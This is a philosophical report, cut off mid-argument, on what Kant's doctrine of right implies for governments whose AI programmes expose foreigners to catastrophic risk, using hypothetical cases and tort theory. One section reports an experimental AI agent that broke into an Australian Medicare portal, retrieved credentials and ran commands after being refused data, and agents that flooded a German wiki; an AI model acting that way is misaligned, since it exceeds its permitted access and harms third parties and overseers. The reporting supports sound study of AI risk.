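# Kant's doctrine of right and states that expose foreigners to catastrophic AI risk

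## The question, the facts and Kant's basic terms

The doctrine of right is Immanuel Kant's theory of law and politics, which explains what people may force one another to do and who may do the forcing. Kant set it out in the Doctrine of Right, the first part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). An earlier essay, *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), covers war and peace between states. He held that only an omnilateral will, meaning a will that unites everyone it binds, can authorise coercion, so nobody may coerce another person by private will alone.

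Governments now back the development of very powerful AI for strategic advantage, and many researchers in the field think that a failure could kill a large part of humanity. Most of the victims would live in other countries and have no vote in the state that took the risk. This report examines what Kant's doctrine of right implies about a government in that position. No published work seems to apply the doctrine to the whole of this problem. Kant wrote about states that armed against each other and about traders who landed on foreign coasts, but he had no theory of unlikely catastrophes. Applying his doctrine to AI therefore means extending it, and the extension may fail in places where Kant's own argument holds.

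### What the two leading governments seek

An executive order that President Donald Trump signed in January 2025 makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and that July the White House titled its AI action plan *Winning the Race*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes more language of this kind, including Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It also cites the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The commission's recommendation is not policy, and it does not show that any such programme exists.

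China's best-known statement of its aims is the State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017, which set the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030 and treated AI as a field of competition between nations. That is also a bid for advantage, but it falls well short of a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear intent on such a race, but they fear that American haste could provoke China into one.

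The evidence supports the claim that both governments want AI partly for the standing and power it brings. The stronger claim, that either is racing to superintelligence whatever the danger, rests mostly on American rhetoric, which is poor evidence of what officials have funded. Kant's question arises even if the stronger claim is false, as soon as a government promotes the technology for its own advantage and people elsewhere bear part of the danger.

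Rendall and colleagues distinguish three dangers in an AI race: a state may lose it, the rivalry may lead to war, or humans may lose control of systems much smarter than they are. Losing would mainly harm the racers, but a nuclear war or a loss of control would also harm people who never entered the race. Rendall and colleagues argue mainly from prudence that the United States would do better to put safety and cooperation first. A government could accept that argument and still say it is willing to gamble, and Kant's doctrine bears on whether it has the right to do so.

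### How likely a catastrophe is

Nobody can measure the chance of such a catastrophe, since none has happened and no accepted theory yields a rate. The available estimates are opinions, which researchers have collected with varying care. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and Rendall and colleagues draw on that survey for their dates. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more.

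The Forecasting Research Institute got lower estimates from a different group in its 2022 tournament on existential risk, where a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record on short-term questions) gave about a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, and the median specialist in AI risk gave 12%. The medians for extinction were about 0.4% and 3%. The two groups debated each other for months but barely changed their estimates.

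These estimates deserve only a little trust. They are a few years old in a field that changes monthly, and forecasters with a good record on next year's elections may not be as reliable about the end of the century. Researchers who build a technology may also overrate its powers. Rendall and colleagues mention sceptics who doubt that even brilliant machines would transform the world quickly, because new ideas must still pass through procurement and production. Anyone they persuade will put the risk lower. Still, informed people disagree by a factor of ten or more. A government that acts on one of these estimates chooses whose judgement to trust on behalf of foreigners who might have chosen differently.

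### Incidents that have crossed a border

No AI system has caused anything close to such a catastrophe, but some have begun to act inside other countries' computers without permission. One of these cases is unusually well documented.

In June 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that ran without the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, using published statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the rest from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. On 18 June (early on 19 June in eastern Australia), the agent (a model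 that acts on its own through tools such as a web browser) tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, where it retrieved public and non-public data, ran commands and wrote files on the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records.

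The Australian government learned of the breach slowly. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August. On 1 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and critics later faulted the company for not raising the breach at that meeting, as HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI* recounts from reporting by The Guardian Australia. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, takes security tips from the public. Staff found the email the next day in a routine sweep. The news did not reach the prime minister's office until nine days after the email was sent, three months after the breach.

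The first account was also wrong, or at least incomplete, about credentials. In the email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but IT-Online's summary of the later statement that OpenAI published on 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI conceded that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to", and it apologised for both the access and its response.

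By then the Australian government had ordered a rapid review. Its *Terms of Reference*, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released on 24 September, covered, among other things, whether existing offences, liabilities and penalties were enough to deter such incidents. On 2 October, ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported a further breach. On 6 October, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. According to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"*, he explained that staff had treated the Medicare breach as a technical problem and had wanted to talk to their technical counterparts. He added that the company now monitors its models live during tests, which had let it notify the state of New South Wales of another breach within 48 hours.

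On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all of the review's recommendations. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* describes a duty on AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, a regulator that can impose significant penalties, and legislation that the government plans to introduce in 2027. The government will also consider changes to the criminal law. One option is an offence of failing to prevent an AI system's misconduct, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which also reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It remains unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*.

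Australia was not the only country affected. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used wikis, including a German one, as message boards. The German site had been nearly dormant for a decade until the agents left roughly 17,000 posts on it, according to the researchers' count in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Metz, Stone and Bleiberg, in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*, report that in September OpenAI notified "dozens" of organisations, including governments and universities, that its models might have bypassed their security or hampered their websites. They also report that models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have carried out hacks.

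Albanese himself called the Medicare hack minor, and access to health statistics is not a small-scale version of mass death. A private company, not a government, caused the hack, and did so unintentionally. The incident is relevant because it shows who made the decisions. OpenAI chose in California how far to trust an unreleased model with access to the open internet, and Australians bore part of the consequences. When that went wrong, the company also chose when and how to tell them. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion, and both said they would welcome a law. Australia now plans a law for frontier companies that want to operate there. It would give Canberra leverage over those companies, but much less over a foreign government's own programme.

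### How right differs from ethics

Kant divided morals into a doctrine of right and a doctrine of virtue, and this division determines what sort of complaint a foreigner could bring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* sets out three conditions that define the scope of right (6:230). (References to Kant give the volume and page of the standard Academy edition, here volume 6, page 230.) Right covers only conduct that can influence other people, it concerns their choices rather than their wishes, and it concerns the form of the relation between people's choices rather than what each person is trying to achieve. In Kant's example of a trade, right requires that both parties freely agree, whatever their reasons for wanting the goods.

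Virtue is about mastering one's passions and doing one's duty for the right reason. People can force one another to pay a debt but not to have a good motive, so Kant, in his lectures on natural right, treated right as the part of morally correct conduct that others may compel (27:1327).

If the question about AI is one of right, the character of the people in government is irrelevant. Ministers might violate right by backing a dangerous programme out of sincere concern for humanity, or act from vanity without violating it. Good results do not settle the matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who improves another person's property without permission. On Kant's view this is wrong even if the owner ends up better off, because the improver has taken over a choice that belonged to the owner. The example suggests that a government could not make an imposed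 danger from AI rightful merely by promising cures and cheap energy to everyone it endangers.

Scholars dispute how far Kant's doctrine of right depends on his ethics. The highest principle of his ethics, the categorical imperative, requires people to act only on maxims that they could will as universal law (4:421). Allen Wood and Marcus Willaschek argue that right stands on its own, while Paul Guyer and Michael Nance defend its place in the wider ethical system. If Wood and Willaschek are right, a reader who rejects the categorical imperative must still answer the arguments about coercion.

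### Freedom and the use of force

Kant wrote that "there is only one innate right," freedom, which he defined as "independence from being constrained by another's choice" (6:237). Each person has it simply by being human, without having to earn it or sign an agreement. Kant means external freedom, which is being able to set and pursue one's own purposes without being subject to someone else's choices, rather than free will.

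Because Kant defines freedom as independence, a person can lose options without losing freedom. A drought that ruins a farmer leaves her with fewer options but does not subject her to anyone. A neighbour who dams the stream to gain power over her does. Similarly, an asteroid that might strike the earth threatens everyone's life but not their freedom in Kant's sense, whereas a risk that a government chooses to create could be a wrong.

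Interpreters disagree about the basis of innate right. Arthur Ripstein's influential reading treats freedom as the formal relation of being one's own master and nobody else's subject. Luigi Caranti bases the right on something more fundamental, the human capacity to set ends, which Kant seems to invoke when he says that people have this right by virtue of their humanity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the two readings as compatible in effect. On either reading, a person in Nairobi has the same innate right as a voter in Ohio, because Kant does not make it depend on citizenship or residence.

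Innate freedom is inherently limited by other people's equal freedom. Kant stated this limit as the universal principle of right. Conduct is rightful if a law that binds everyone equally could permit it and still leave each person free, and Kant applied the same standard to the maxim, or policy, on which someone acts (6:230). The principle concerns how one person's choices relate to another's. If I open a bakery and ruin yours, you lose customers but remain free to bake, and we can both live under a law that lets anyone open a bakery. But no law that left everyone equally free could permit me to lock you in your kitchen.

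Kant thought that right carries with it an authorisation to use force (6:231). Force hinders freedom, but some uses of freedom also hinder other people's freedom under universal law, and that is what makes them wrong. Force that stops such an action hinders a hindrance to freedom, and so is consistent with equal freedom. If I lock you in the kitchen, and a man breaks down the door and holds me back while you leave, he has used force on me but has taken nothing I had a right to.

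The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this in terms of amounts, so that the wrongdoer loses as much freedom as the victim regains. That makes the idea easier to picture, but it is probably risky because it suggests that a large enough gain in freedom for some could make up for a loss to others. Kant's argument does not depend on comparing amounts of freedom, because I had no right to lock the door and so have no claim to compensation when someone opens it.

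Kant held that the state exists to secure each person's freedom along with everyone else's, not to promote their welfare. People disagree about what happiness consists in, and he thought a ruler who imposed his own idea of it would treat his subjects as children (8:290–91).

### The state of nature and the civil condition

Kant's political theory begins with the problem that if force may be used against wrongful conduct, someone has to decide what counts as wrongful. In a state of nature, people affect one another but have no common lawgiver, judge or enforcer. Kant argued that even if people are good-natured and law-abiding, each has a right in this condition to do "what seems right and good to it" without depending on another's opinion, so none is secure against violence from the others (6:312). For example, two honest farmers can disagree about a boundary. If the stronger one enforces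 his view, the other is subject to his choice, even though he is sincere. Kant called the state of nature a condition devoid of justice because it has no competent judge to settle disputes about rights.

The remedy is a civil condition, in which public law, courts and force settle what belongs to each person. Kant held that people who cannot avoid affecting one another have a duty to enter it. The state's coercion differs from the stronger farmer's because the state can claim to act on a will that includes both farmers. Why only such a will suffices requires a separate argument.

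Within a country, most people live in some sort of civil condition. Kant described states, however, as being by nature in a lawless condition with each other, in which the stronger prevails even when nobody is fighting (6:344). Treaties have multiplied since he wrote, so the description is no longer wholly fair, but it fits AI risk rather well. The median specialist and the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament differed sixfold on the chance of an AI catastrophe, and no international court has the authority to decide which estimate a government must act on. A government that accepts the lower estimate acts on what seems right and good to it, and so would a neighbour that took up arms because of the higher one.

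Kant divides public law into three branches. The right of a state governs people within one country, the right of nations governs states in their dealings with each other, and cosmopolitan right governs the dealings of states with foreign persons and peoples. In §43 of the Doctrine of Right, he argues that the three depend on each other. Because the earth's surface is closed, people cannot scatter beyond one another's reach, and if any one branch lacks freedom under law, the framework of the others "is unavoidably undermined and must finally collapse" (6:311).

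Kant asserted this in a single sentence. He probably meant that nobody holds conclusively what an outsider can take away with no law to stop him. This can be true even though Belgians have had working courts for generations without a world legislature. An Australian statute can give a woman in Perth an enforceable right to life against her neighbours, her employer and her own government, but not against a decision that another government takes in secret. Her right holds for now, as long as foreigners leave it alone, which is roughly what Kant meant when he called a right provisional. On this reading, a state that endangers people abroad harms the legal order they live under even if the danger never materialises. That goes further than Kant did, since he was thinking of war.

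### Three cases

Real programmes mix secrecy with regulation and public aims with private ones, so this report uses three simpler, hypothetical cases. State A has 340 million people and state B has 1.4 billion, about the populations of the United States and China, in a world of 8.2 billion.

In Case 1, the government of A runs a secret crash programme to build AI that would give it a decisive lead over every rival. Neither A's public nor anyone abroad knows how dangerous the work is.

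In Case 2, state A leaves the work to private laboratories. Its legislature licenses them under a public statute, and outside auditors check the laboratories' work. The OpenAI incident is closest to this case, though much less law applied to it than the case assumes.

In Case 3, A and B agree on joint limits, hold each other to them and continue development within them. No third state takes part in the agreement.

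Suppose that in each case the work carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, or 820 million people, spread evenly over the world's population. That amounts to 8.2 million expected deaths. A has about 4% of the world's people, so 96% of those deaths, nearly 7.9 million, fall outside it. A and B together have about 21%, so in Case 3 79% of the people exposed, about 6.5 billion, belong to neither state.

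| Case | Who decides | People outside the deciding state or states | Expected deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Secret crash programme | A's government alone | 7.86 billion (96%) | 7.86 million |
| 2. Licensed laboratories | A's legislature, regulators and auditors | 7.86 billion (96%) | 7.86 million |
| 3. Joint limits | A and B by agreement | 6.46 billion (79%) | 6.46 million |

The figures are illustrative. The 1% is lower than the superforecasters' median for a catastrophe of the same size, but their estimate covers all AI until 2100, while the 1% covers a single course of action. Holding the risk constant across the cases is also unrealistic. Good audits and a well-kept agreement would presumably lower it, which is a strong reason to want them. The risk is held constant here so that the cases can be compared by who had some part in the decision. Only a handful of officials did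 in Case 1, while the institutions of two large states did in Case 3. In all three cases, most of the people who might die had no part in it.

A utilitarian would compare the expected deaths with the expected benefit. If the programme could be expected to save 20 million lives through better medicine, that might justify 8.2 million expected deaths. Kant's universal principle of right instead makes an action's rightness depend on whether it leaves everyone's freedom intact under a common law, and a surplus of lives saved does not show that it does. The share of expected deaths that fall abroad does not affect the test either. If the population of A doubled overnight, that share would shrink, but each foreigner's position would be exactly the same.

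The size of the totals makes that position seem clearer than it is. A 1% chance that a tenth of humanity dies gives each person a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, and 99 times in 100 nothing happens to anyone. The first condition of right is that conduct influences other people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "influence" is vague enough to include remote and minor effects. Almost anything a large state does slightly affects strangers' prospects. A one-in-a-thousand chance of death is much more than a slight effect, but if the catastrophe never happens, the stranger has lost neither her life nor her property, and it takes an argument to show that she has lost any freedom.

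## Whether exposing someone to risk wrongs them

Suppose state A completes its secret programme and no catastrophe follows. Ten years later, a woman in Nairobi learns that the programme had given her a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. She still has her health and her house, and she has carried out every plan she made. Arthur Ripstein's reading of Kant implies that A did not wrong her by exposing her to this risk, but a footnote in *Toward Perpetual Peace* implies that A wronged her and was already doing so before it built anything.

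### Risk that comes to nothing

Ripstein calls a person's body, abilities and property her means, and holds that she is free if she is the one who decides what to use them for. He argues in *Authority and Coercion* that private people can interfere with this freedom in only three ways. They can injure her or damage her property, break a contract with her, or use her or her property for a purpose she does not share. Someone who ties a balloon to her toe while she sleeps uses her in this third way, even if he does her no harm. On this account, harming her without doing any of these three things does not interfere with her freedom.

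Danger is not on the list either. In *Civil Recourse and Separation of Wrongs and Remedies*, a paper on tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence and trespass), Ripstein (2011) writes, "You do not have a right that your means be secure." He holds that you have a right only that others not damage your means by acting in ways that typically cause such damage. He reasons that a person whose means are at risk can still use them as she sees fit. Throughout the programme, the woman in Nairobi could have let, sold or painted her house, and no official in A had a say.

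Ripstein also denies that wrongs come in degrees. An action either violates a person's right or does not, just as a man either is someone's uncle or is not, so a small chance of a wrong is not a small wrong. The 8.2 million expected deaths in the three cases are a good reason for fear, but on this account they do not amount to a violation of anyone's right.

Weinrib (1989), in *The Special Morality of Tort Law*, draws a similar structure from Aristotle and Kant. He treats doing harm and suffering it as a single unit, and a programme that endangers people but ends without harming anyone contains only half of that unit. Negligence law mostly works this way too. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, explain that a claimant must prove actual damage, so exposure to a risk alone gives her no claim, even if the risk was foreseeable and unreasonable. They think the law should drop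 this requirement.

For Ripstein, negligence requires both damage and conduct that was too dangerous to the person who suffered the damage. So even if 820 million people died, A would have wronged none of them if it had been as careful as right required.

The difference between exposing people to risk and using what belongs to them matters for the Medicare breach. A person who deliberately uses someone else's server without permission commits a trespass, even if he thinks the server is his own and no patient loses anything. But he must intend to use that server, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the model to use Medicare's. Ripstein's theory, which concerns human choices, does not settle whether the company answers for the agent's use as if the company had used the server itself. A training run that stays inside a data centre in Texas is an easier case, because it uses nothing that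 belongs to anyone in Nairobi.

Ripstein holds that people may prevent a wrong as well as seek redress for it, just as you may hold on to your coat when I try to take it. Someone might therefore be entitled to stop A's programme even though it would probably have injured nobody. But he also points out that the limits of justified prevention are unsettled if the limits of acceptable conduct are.

### The lawless neighbour

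Kant begins his footnote (8:349) by accepting most of what Ripstein says. He wrote that people generally assume I may not treat someone as an enemy unless he has actively harmed me, and he called this "completely right" if both of us live in a civil condition, where the authorities have power over us both and so give each of us security against the other. In a state of nature, my neighbour deprives me of that security. He harms me simply "by existing next to me", because the lawlessness of his condition makes him "a constant threat to me". I may therefore require him to enter a common legal order with me or leave my vicinity.

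Kant mentioned both a threat and a lack of law, and either could be what injures foreigners. If it is the threat, a state with a hazardous AI programme injures them more than a careful state does. But if the injury comes from the lack of law, a state cannot remove it by taking more care.

Most of the evidence suggests that Kant located the wrong in the lack of law rather than in the risk. He distinguished harm by deed (*facto*) from harm by an unjust condition (*statu iniusto*), and he attributed the injury to the condition. He did not ask the neighbour to disarm or to be more careful. Even a gentle neighbour must submit to common courts, and a heavily armed one who does so meets Kant's demand. This agrees with his claim in the Doctrine of Right that even good-natured people are insecure against each other without a common judge.

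But danger matters to some extent, because the neighbour can also satisfy Kant by moving away, which would be pointless if his lawlessness harmed me at any distance. Once he leaves, he can no longer affect me. Kant's general principle in the same footnote includes this condition, since it requires all people who can influence one another to belong to some civil constitution. He was thinking of hostilities, but an accident that crosses a border is also an influence. He also counted it as a state of war when only one party can physically affect the other. On this principle, A is not excused by the fact that Kenya has no programme that could endanger A.

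The most plausible reading of Kant's footnote is that my neighbour injures me when he can affect me and we share no law that governs how he does it. This reading is compatible with Ripstein's account, which describes people who have courts. Ripstein argues in *Authority and Coercion* that rights are not properly enforceable where they depend on each party's strength. His rule that risk alone wrongs nobody is fair to the person at risk because public authorities can set a speed limit before anyone is hurt and make a careless driver pay afterwards. No such authority governs both A and the woman in Nairobi, so A cannot simply apply the rule to her and claim not to have wronged her.

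The footnote gives her only limited help, because its objection applies to A's whole relation to other countries and adds little about AI in particular. A was a lawless neighbour to Kenya before it had an AI programme, and Kenya is one to A. The objection therefore does not distinguish the state that takes the risk from the state exposed to it, and on this account the injury is no greater when the risk rises from one in a billion to one in ten.

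Two years later, in the Doctrine of Right, Kant wrote that people who mean to stay in a lawless condition do one another no wrong when they fight, but do wrong in the highest degree by wanting to stay there (6:307–8). Scholars call this a formal wrong, rather than an injury to a particular party. This later text is harsher on states, but if it governs, the wrong A does is perhaps not a wrong to the woman in Nairobi in particular. She could reply that Kant's concession covers parties who all mean to stay lawless, so it may not cover a country that has offered to submit to common rules and been refused. That reply goes beyond anything Kant wrote about risk.

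Kant's passage on public debt is closer to the AI case. He wanted to forbid states to borrow for their struggles with each other, partly because one state's eventual bankruptcy would drag down others that had done nothing to deserve it and so do them "a public injury" (8:346). Here a government takes a risk to gain power, and outsiders who are not its targets share the loss. Kant thought other states could at least ally against such a government, apparently before it went bankrupt. But he located the injury in the bankruptcy itself, which he called "ultimately unavoidable". The passage therefore supports early resistance to a policy that is sure to end in ruin for others, but it does not show that a 1% chance of ruin already injures them.

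### Whether risk takes something away

Some philosophers think that risk by itself makes the exposed person worse off, whether or not she shares a legal order with the person who creates it. In *The Moral Significance of Risking* and a later book, John Oberdiek bases this view on autonomy, meaning a person's ability to shape her own life. According to *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm*, which rejects his conclusion, he argues that people need enough safe options and that a risk can harm them by removing some. He compares risks to traps laid where another person might walk, which leave her fewer safe places to go even if she never steps in one.

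A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, objected that such a risk "limits" a person's options only metaphorically. A trap closes a path, but it is much less clear what option a person loses to a danger that she never learns of and that never comes about. The comparison is even harder to apply to AI, because a walker can avoid a trap by taking another path, whereas the risk of a global catastrophe makes every path slightly more dangerous. Whether the woman in Nairobi has fewer safe options depends on whether an option with an added one-in-a-thousand chance of death still counts as safe.

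A Kantian has a further reason to doubt Oberdiek's argument, since on Kant's view people can lose options, as in a drought, without losing any freedom. The argument would have to show that the woman became subject to A's choice, which does not follow from her loss of options alone.

His work is more useful for deciding how to describe a risk when nobody knows its true size. According to Jotwell's review of *Imposing Risk*, he thinks someone who creates a risk must describe it in a way that he could justify to the people exposed. He rejects relying on whatever the risk-taker happens to believe. If A's officials chose the superforecasters' 2% over the specialists' 12% because it suited them, they would fail this test even if 2% turned out to be right.

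Gregory Keating asks what care people owe each other, whether or not an unrealised risk is a wrong. Economists of law often answer with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. A person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L), or B < P × L. In the three cases, P × L is the 8.2 million expected deaths, so a precaution that halved the risk would be worth taking if its burden were less than the loss of 4.1 million lives. Keating calls this the standard of a rational individual, who may accept a loss to himself now for a larger benefit to himself later. He argues that reasonable people look for terms that others with different aims could accept as free equals. A total does not show whether the people who bear a risk are the same people who profit from it.

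Keating therefore weighs the freedom of those who act against the security of those they endanger. He gives security priority because people need it to act effectively at all. Ripstein would object that freedom and security, so understood, are interests that each person has on her own, whereas a wrong is something one person does to another. In *Reasonableness and Risk*, Keating (2025) replies to other critics that persons, unlike law, have intrinsic value, so the law's formal concepts must serve people's interests. This reply is attractive but departs from Kant, who did not derive rights from interests.

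### Ordinary life and the training run

Almost everything people do endangers someone, so any right against being exposed to risk would seem to forbid almost everything, including driving. Philosophers call this objection the problem of paralysis. Road crashes kill roughly 1.2 million people a year, so the 8.2 million expected deaths in the three cases equal about seven years of road deaths worldwide.

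*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two replies to the paralysis objection. One is that a risk violates rights only above some threshold. The other is that people may infringe rights against risk as long as they compensate those whose rights they infringe. Both face serious practical problems, and the paper concludes that the objection looks fatal unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, is more hopeful. He argues that risks can violate rights, but that an acceptable theory must also respect the rights of the people who create the risks, since a ban on all risk would leave nobody free to act.

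The objection defeats an absolute right against risk, but it does not show that an AI training run is morally like a drive to work. *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition* contrasts Hand's formula with George Fletcher's theory that fairness depends on whether people expose each other to similar risks. Two pilots flying near each other create about equal risks for each other, but both also endanger the farmer below, who does not endanger them. The table compares three activities by whether the risk is mutual and on three other points.

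| | Airliner over foreign land | Reactor near a border | Frontier training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Fairly high between states, low for the farmer | Depends on whether the neighbour has reactors | Low outside the few states that can do it |
| Reversibility | Deaths are final, but the damage is local | Land may be unusable for decades | Loss of control might be permanent and worldwide |
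| Compensation | Airlines and insurers can usually pay | Operators pay up to a limit under treaties that many states have not joined | Nobody could pay for the worst case |
| Who sets the standard | States jointly, and the state below controls its airspace | Mainly the national regulator, under treaties | The developer and its own government |

The airliner's risk is the easiest to reconcile with equal freedom. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a foreign airline needs a state's permission to run scheduled flights over its territory, and governments agree on safety standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization. The farmer did not choose the risk, but her own government helped set it and can close its airspace.

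A reactor near a border is a harder case. The Soviet Union belonged to none of the nuclear liability treaties when Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and it paid no compensation to the countries that the fallout reached. People in those countries also had no say in the reactor's design. Chernobyl shows that states sometimes impose serious risks on foreigners without their agreement, but it is weak evidence that states are entitled to do so.

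Compensation often makes a dangerous but useful activity acceptable. Endörfer describes it as a compromise between banning such an activity and letting its victims bear the loss. Keating has a similar idea of a "conditional wrong", in which an activity may be permissible if those who run it pay for the harm it does. A could meet that condition for smaller accidents, such as a damaged server, but not for a catastrophic training run. Even at $1 million per death, compensation for 820 million deaths would come to $820 trillion, about seven times the world's annual output. The dead could not collect it, and A might no longer have a working treasury.

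Given these differences, someone can object to a training run without objecting to cars and aircraft. It does not follow that every training run is wrong. Most carry no appreciable risk of catastrophe, and a sufficiently safe one would be easier to defend than many old reactors.

### Why equal freedom gives no number

Many different limits on risk could satisfy Kant's universal principle of right. Suppose one law lets each person create at most a one-in-a-million chance of death for anyone else in a year, and another allows one in ten thousand. Both bind everyone equally, and under both people can own things, make plans and demand redress for damage. The stricter law gives people more security but less room to act, and the principle does not determine how much of one to give up for the other.

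It does exclude the extremes. If no risk were allowed, nobody could light a stove in a block of flats, and if any risk were allowed, people could destroy each other's means at will. It also excludes a law that lets A's laboratories take risks that nobody else may take.

The demand that a law apply to everyone also supports a limited argument against A's 1% risk, although this argument goes beyond anything in Kant. If each of the 193 member states of the United Nations ran one programme with the same risk as A's, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99¹⁹³, or about 86%. A law that allowed this would hardly secure anyone's freedom, so A cannot defend its 1% risk as one that every state may impose. The total would fall to about 1 in 5,000 if each state's risk were one in a million, and to about 1 in 50,000 if it were one in ten million, but the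 idea of equal freedom does not determine which total is low enough. The result also depends on whether the law limits risk per state, per programme or per year. A law that permitted only one programme worldwide would keep the total at 1%, but someone would have to decide who runs it.

Ripstein accepts that property rights require me to take adequate care for your safety but do not tell me how careful to be. The standard has to take account of my freedom and your security, and where it is set can matter a great deal to both of us. It must also be the same for both of us, so neither can simply act on his own answer. An institution has to decide what counts as careful enough.

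Courts usually do so by asking what ordinary careful people do. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), the House of Lords considered the case of a woman hit in the road by a ball from a nearby cricket ground. Ripstein draws some rough rules from Lord Reid's speech: people may ignore far-fetched risks and may normally ignore tiny ones, but they must stop if the risk is real, even if that means cricket can't be played there. Under a later case, a person may not ignore even a tiny risk if he could achieve the same purpose just as well in a way that is significantly safer for others.

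These rules work for cricket because people have played it for centuries and know roughly what care requires. The handful of companies that train frontier models are still working that out, and if the standard were their common practice, they could set it themselves by all doing the same thing. Keating thinks any rule that defers to custom could legitimate "unacceptably large risk impositions that happen to be common" (quoted in Jotwell's review of his book). The last of the rough rules is more useful. If A could get the same benefit from a slower and safer programme, it should not take the extra risk, however small. But a government that wants a decisive lead will answer that a slower programme would not give it the same benefit.

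### The result for the three cases

On Ripstein's account, if no catastrophe follows, the risk has wronged nobody in any of the three cases. If a catastrophe does follow, whether anyone was wronged depends on whether the conduct was too dangerous, and the cases differ in the standard for judging that. In Case 1, the only standard is the private opinion of the officials who took the risk. In Case 2, a court could apply A's statute, and in Case 3 it could apply the limits that A and B agreed on, but nobody from Kenya helped to write either standard.

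Kant's footnote implies that A wrongs people abroad even if no catastrophe occurs. In Case 1, A can affect billions of foreigners and shares no law with them that governs how it does so. In Case 2, licences and audits may lower the danger, and they subject the laboratories to public law at home, but A still shares no such law with people abroad. In Case 3, A and B have begun to do what Kant required, but only towards each other, and the 6.46 billion people in other countries still share no such law with either state. The woman in Nairobi can therefore object in all three cases, even if she was never hurt and the risk was small. Her objection is that A, alone or with B, decided how much danger was acceptable for her, and A could not answer that its figure was sensible unless it had some authority over her.

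## Who can authorise a risk that falls on everyone

Kant developed his account of authority over strangers in the part of the Doctrine of Right that deals with property. A person who fences off a field orders everyone else on earth to keep out, and Kant argued that only a will uniting all of them could entitle him to give that order. If the same requirement applied to exposing people to danger, it would rule out A's programme. But A has not ordered the woman in Nairobi to do or avoid anything, so extending the requirement to her case needs further argument.

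### How one person's claim can bind everyone

Kant spread the argument over §§8, 14 and 15. Put in order, it has six steps.

1. If I declare that a field is mine, I declare that everyone else must stay off it, even when I am somewhere else (6:255).
2. Nobody had that obligation before I made the declaration.
3. One person's will cannot be a coercive law for everyone, because the others would then be subject to his choice (6:256).
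4. It must still be possible to own things, since otherwise people would have to leave usable things unused although nobody's freedom required it (6:246).
5. So my claim can bind others only as part of a will that unites everyone who can come into practical relations with one another (6:263).
6. That will also needs enough power to assure each person that the rest will keep to the law. Only a civil condition provides this, so outside one I own the field provisionally (6:256, 6:264).

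The will in the fifth step is the omnilateral will, which does not require everyone to approve each purchase of land. In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, a chapter of *Force and Freedom* (2009), Ripstein compares the omnilateral will to legal rules that give people powers, such as the power to make a will. Public law gives everyone a general power to acquire things, and I can use it without consulting anybody. Acquiring a field is "a unilateral exercise of an omnilateral power". If I had to get everyone's consent each time, my use of the field would depend on what every other person happened to want, which is the sort of subjection Kant was trying to avoid.

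The united will has to include everyone who can come into practical relations. Kant wrote that even if an original contract settles who owns what, acquisition stays provisional until the contract includes the whole human race (6:266). The duty to leave the state of nature, which he called the postulate of public right, holds between all people who cannot avoid living side by side (6:307). *The Postulate of Public Right* (Capps and Rivers 2024) describes it as a duty that people owe to each other and may force each other to perform. In 1797 a farmer in Prussia and a fisherman in the Pacific could do very little to each other, but a programme that might kill people anywhere brings the officials who run it into practical relations with everyone alive.

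### An agreement between two powers

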